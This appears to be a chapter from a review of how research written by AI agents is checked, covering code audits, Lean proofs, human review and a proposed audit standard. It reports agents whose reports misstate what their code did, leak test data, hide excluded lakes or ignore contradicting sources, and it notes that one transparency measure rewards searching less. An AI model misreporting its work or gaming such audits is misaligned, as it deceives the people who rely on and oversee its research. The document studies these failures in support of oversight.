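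In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how often agent-written reports agree with their code repositories. They could audit only 96 of 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing from the rest. People found at least one serious discrepancy in 28 of the 96. Ten repositories implemented a substantially different method from the one in the report, and seven let test data or answers leak into training or tuning, which can inflate results.

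Rerunning the code doesn't replace reading it. Reported results reproduced in 33 repositories, but 8 of those still had a discrepancy, such as a report that credited an improvement to a technique the code didn't use. A failed rerun is also weak evidence of an error. In one case, the score came out lower than reported because a file that should have held the trained model contained a web page.

Shen and colleagues built an automated auditor, ReAgent, that reads the code and then runs it. They compared its reading of the code with that of two other auditors, all using GPT-5.4. The counts follow from their published rates:

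| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories missed, out of 28 | Consistent repositories flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 5 | 16 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 9 | 47 |
| An earlier auditing method, adapted to the task | 0 | 66 |

ReAgent's false-pass rate is about 18% and its false-rejection rate about 24%, similar to those of many citation verifiers. It flagged seven of the eight repositories that had a discrepancy but still reproduced their results. The adapted method missed no discrepancies, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

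Such an auditor could find the skipped lakes in the council's report, because the script contradicts the statement that the analysis covered all 60. If the report had disclosed the exclusion, the text would match the code, and the auditor would have nothing to flag even though the analysis would still be biased. Shen and colleagues make the same point about flawed assumptions and poor experimental designs.

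All these checks depend on records that developers often don't release. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with execution logs or random seeds, the starting values needed to repeat a run exactly.

### Mathematics and computer-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strongest checks. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, so readers don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

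According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 have versions in Lean. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites that figure and quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch reported that three manuscripts were withdrawn over a sign error, an example of what can go wrong in a written argument.

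TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, while the results form 372 groups. This kind of selection does much less harm in mathematics than in experimental science, because a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. An experimental scientist who published only the best tenth of 4,000 attempts would report many chance results.

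However, Lean checks only the formal version, which a model usually writes from the paper and which can differ from it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, but the written proof is still wrong. A successful Lean check could miss a sign error in a manuscript in the same way.

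OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time contains subtler differences. One step of the paper solves an equation *Nφ* = *F*, where *N* is the derivative in a fixed direction, and bounds the size of the solution. Write ‖*F*‖ₘ for the largest value reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m*. The paper states that

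‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

while the closest theorem in the Lean code states that

‖*φ*‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

where *C* and *K* depend on *m* but not on *F*. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of *F*. The difference comes from the proofs. Both add up terms over all pairs of whole numbers *k*, and the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³ in the paper and 1/|*k*|⁴ in the code. Such a sum converges whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so the paper's bound also looks correct, but Lean hasn't checked it. Another estimate in the paper differs from its Lean version in both its form and its proof.

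These differences don't undermine the main theorem, because Lean has verified the formal proof of it. They matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper or learn whether the written argument works. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and compare the formal statement, including its definitions, with the one in the paper. The definitions need care because Lean assigns 0 to some undefined expressions, for instance, so a formal statement can appear to cover a case where the original makes no sense.

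Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. The proof doesn't establish how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong, but experience suggests that it happens often enough to matter. Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements.

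### Dividing the work between people and tools

Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim in the paper, the formal version of it that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is right for the formal version. In their framework, a person makes the final decision on whether that version matches the claim in the paper.

The person makes decisions at four points:

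1. Before the checks, the person states the claims, what would count as success, and any interpretation that the software must not choose for itself.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how they interpreted ambiguous claims.
3. After an audit has compared each formal version with the original claim, the person decides what to do about every difference.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of which decisions were human and which came from the AI.

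The software fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an easier claim can't replace a hard one. It writes a new version of each claim for every tool, because copying one tool's version would spread any misreading to the others. It then translates each formal version literally back into a sentence for comparison. The audit also changes one assumption at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes without an assumption that should matter, the formal version probably never used it.

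Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two short claims. One was that the largest value of *xe*⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded, and only the author can say which was meant. Lean and the Wolfram Language refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB was inconclusive on both.

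The example shows how the method works but not how well. Nobody ran the audit or made the human decisions, and Eigner and colleagues haven't measured how many mistranslations the method finds or how much time it takes. One model wrote the formal versions for all three tools, so it could misread a claim the same way three times. For large batches, they suggest that people concentrate on ambiguous claims, disagreements between tools and inexact back-translations. If the model misread a claim the same way for every tool, the claim would appear to have no problems and might never reach a person.

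The framework is also meant for other fields. In statistics, the formal version is the script that runs the analysis. For the council's report, the audit would check whether the script covers the 60 lakes the report describes.

### A standard for auditable claims

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for research agents called Auditable Autonomous Research. An agent meets it if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewer gets the report, the cited sources and a map linking each claim to its sources through recorded steps of reasoning. Four measures show how well an agent does:

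- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete recorded path back to their sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source really supports the claim, as judged by a verifier with a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of contradictions among the retrieved sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

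Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the first three with an invented report that makes three claims from four sources. The report scores 33% for coverage, 25% for soundness and 0% for transparency without recorded reasoning, and 100% on all three with it. They haven't tested the standard on real agents, so its error rates are unknown.

The council's report would get these scores:

| Measure | Score | Reason |
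|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | 10/12, or 83% | The agent's analysis and the conclusion have no recorded path. |
| Provenance soundness | 10/10, or 100% | Every cited source supports its claim. |
| Contradiction transparency | 0/1, or 0% | The agent read a study that contradicts a cited one and didn't mention it. |
| Audit effort | A few minutes for each cited fact, perhaps hours for the analysis | An expert would have to reconstruct the analysis from the script. |

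An ordinary source check gives only the second row. Coverage would show a reviewer which two claims most need attention, and transparency would reveal the study that the agent read and ignored.

The standard would handle the smoothed conclusion less well. The agent would have to link the conclusion to its sources to give it a complete path. If the agent linked it to all ten, soundness would fall to 10/20, or 50%, because none of them would support so broad a claim. But soundness judges each source separately, so a careful conclusion that needed several sources together would lose as many points. A reviewer would still have to judge the conclusion against all the evidence at once, as SmoothScore does.

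The analysis of the 60 lakes also fits the standard poorly, because the standard defines a source as outside evidence with a web address or identifier. This leaves no obvious place for a script or a run log. Adding the kinds of evidence that Meng and colleagues require for numbers and methods would fill this gap, and an auditor could then discover that the script had skipped some lakes.

Two of the measures could reward the wrong behaviour. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. The council's analysis has no path, so it would look like the easiest claim to audit. And because the transparency measure counts only contradictions among sources the agent retrieved, an agent could improve its score by searching less. The second study of shallow lakes doesn't lower the score because the agent never found it. The faulty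 measurements at Lake Orrin don't affect any of the four measures. The council would need to ask someone who knows how the laboratory measured algae, or have the lake measured again, to find them.
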